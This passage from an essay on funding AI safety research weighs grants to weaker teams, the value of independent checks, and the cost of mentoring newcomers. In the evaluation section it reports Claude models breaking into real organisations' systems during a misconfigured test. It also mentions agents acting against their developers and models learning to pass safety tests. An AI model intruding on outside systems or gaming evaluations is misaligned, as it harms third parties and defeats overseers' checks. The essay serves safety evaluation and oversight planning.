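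Some interpretability work consists of searching thousands of possible explanations for the one that scores best. AI is improving fastest at this kind of task, so a funder can postpone large searches if it needs the staff or money more urgently elsewhere.

Theory is harder to give to weaker teams because the difficult part is choosing assumptions that describe real AI systems. Computers can check many proofs, and AI can increasingly prove a theorem once someone has stated it. But a correct theorem about an unrealistic system can waste months of other people's work, or reassure a developer who doesn't notice that the assumptions are unrealistic. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, whom the Alignment Project funds, are studying questions such as what an AI system should remember and what it should deliberately forget. Their answers will depend heavily on how well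 they model a system that adapts to its users.

A funder should make a few small grants to unknown theorists but put most of its effort into recruiting strong ones. The small grants are worth making because they are cheap and nobody knows where the next important idea will come from. A bad idea does little harm if its author has no influence over whether a company releases a model, and anyone can ignore it. But experts have to read many papers to find the few good ones, so a funder that pays for hundreds of weak theory projects may use up the attention of the people best able to do the work.

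### Evaluating models that people already use

Safety evaluations of models that companies or the public are already using are the worst place to lower standards, because someone may act on the result the same day. They also often need access that only a company can give. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. It examined the danger that AI agents inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes. A company is unlikely to open its systems to dozens of inexperienced teams, so a bad evaluator may take a place that a better one could have used.

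Badly run evaluations can also cause harm directly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests, all built by one outside partner, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth only later, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The incidents show how much damage a simple mistake can do in this kind of work, but they don't show that the partner was weak, since strong teams make configuration errors too.

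The best argument for accepting weaker evaluators is that strong ones are scarce, and without more evaluators companies may end up judging their own models. An inexperienced outsider might notice something the company missed. A funder can get much of this benefit by paying weaker teams to look for problems without letting them declare a model safe. If a team reports that a model helped it plan a crime, others can repeat the test. But if the team finds nothing, the model may be safe or the team may not have looked hard enough.

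### How much a check is worth

Suppose a weaker team wants to evaluate a new method for keeping AI models honest. It has a 5 percent chance of producing a result worth $100 million. It also has a 2 percent chance of wrongly finding that the method works, which would lead a company to rely on it and do $200 million of harm. Stronger researchers would have to supervise the team, and the time they spent would be worth $2 million to other projects. Leaving out the grant itself, the expected value in millions of dollars is

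0.05 × 100 − 0.02 × 200 − 2 = −1

The funder should refuse, even if the team offers to work for free. Now suppose a second team checks every favourable result before anyone relies on it, and catches nine in ten of the false ones. The chance of false assurance falls to 0.2 percent, and the expected value becomes

0.05 × 100 − 0.002 × 200 − 2 = +2.6

So the funder can afford to spend up to $2.6 million on the grant and the check together.

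| Share of false results caught | Expected value before the grant and the check |
|---|---|
| None | −$1.0 million |
| 25% | $0 |
| 50% | +$1.0 million |
| 90% | +$2.6 million |

Even a mediocre check can make the project worthwhile if it is cheap. A strict check that catches nine in ten false results could wrongly reject half of the true ones, and the project's expected value would still be slightly above zero.

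Finding a check that works this well is difficult. If both teams use the same test, and the model has learned to behave well on it, both will make the same mistake, so the second team should use a different method whenever it can. A funder can also test the checkers by giving them some models that researchers have trained to misbehave and counting how many they catch. Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so the count probably overstates the checkers' ability.

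If no good check exists, the funder can still reduce the harm by getting the company to agree beforehand that a favourable result will lead only to more research, not a release.

### Mentors and the time to train people

Weak early projects also train people. Someone who makes poor progress on a six-month project in 2027 may be part of a strong team in 2029. This is the best general argument for lowering the funding bar, since it applies even to projects that produce nothing. But it holds only if the new researchers have enough time left to use what they have learned, and if they contribute at least as much to the field as their training takes from it.

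Training newcomers depends on mentors, and money can't quickly produce more of them. If 20 experienced researchers can each spare one day a week, and each newcomer needs that much guidance, the field can train 20 people at a time. Doubling the number of stipends would leave half of the newcomers without a mentor or give everyone half as much help. People who check the work of AI agents also need time from many of the same experts.

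Suppose a newcomer takes up a fifth of a mentor's time for a year, produces nothing useful in that time, and then works alone at half the mentor's speed. Training takes 2.4 months of the mentor's work, and the newcomer needs another 4.8 months to make that up. Training is therefore worthwhile only if at least 17 months remain before the deadline, or nearly 22 if half of newcomers leave the field after training.

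| Months left | Net gain per newcomer if everyone stays | Net gain if half leave |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −2.4 months | −2.4 months |
| 18 | +0.6 months | −0.9 months |
| 24 | +3.6 months | +0.6 months |
| 43 | +13.1 months | +5.4 months |

With a deadline in late 2028, a training programme that starts now would barely make up for the mentors' time if half of its students left. With a deadline in mid-2030, it would be well worth that time. Uncertainty about the date slightly strengthens the case for training, because a late deadline would give the new researchers years to work. If every student stays, the programme gains 3.6 months of a mentor's work when the deadline is fixed at 24 months away, and 5.4 months when it could come in any month but is 24 months away on average.

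AI makes this calculation less reliable. If agents soon do most of what a junior researcher does, newcomers may never reach half of a mentor's speed in any useful sense. But people who have learned to judge research may become more valuable as agents produce more of it. Training programmes should probably spend less time on engineering and more on deciding whether a result is believable. Replications are good practice for this, and they save mentors time because mentors already know roughly what the student should find.

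When little time is left, recruiting experienced people from other fields is better than training beginners. If a mathematician needs a fifth of a mentor's time for four months and then works as fast as the mentor, they will make up for the mentor's lost work less than five months after starting. Coefficient Giving's grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute follows this approach. But people who are brilliant in one field may take much longer than four months to learn which problems matter in another.

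A funder can also make more mentoring available. It could pay employers to release experienced researchers for a day a week, or hire assistants to take over their administrative work. It should ask every applicant who will supervise the project and for how many hours, then count those hours among the resources the project needs. One AI governance project on the Long-term Future Fund's list had already arranged for experienced researchers to act as mentors, which made it a better prospect than a similar project whose applicant would have needed the funder to find a mentor.

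Longer training needs more caution. A three-year doctorate that starts in January 2027 ends in January 2030, between the two forecast dates. Students can do useful work before they graduate, so a funder can still make such grants. It could ask for a project that is expected to produce something in its first year that others can use.
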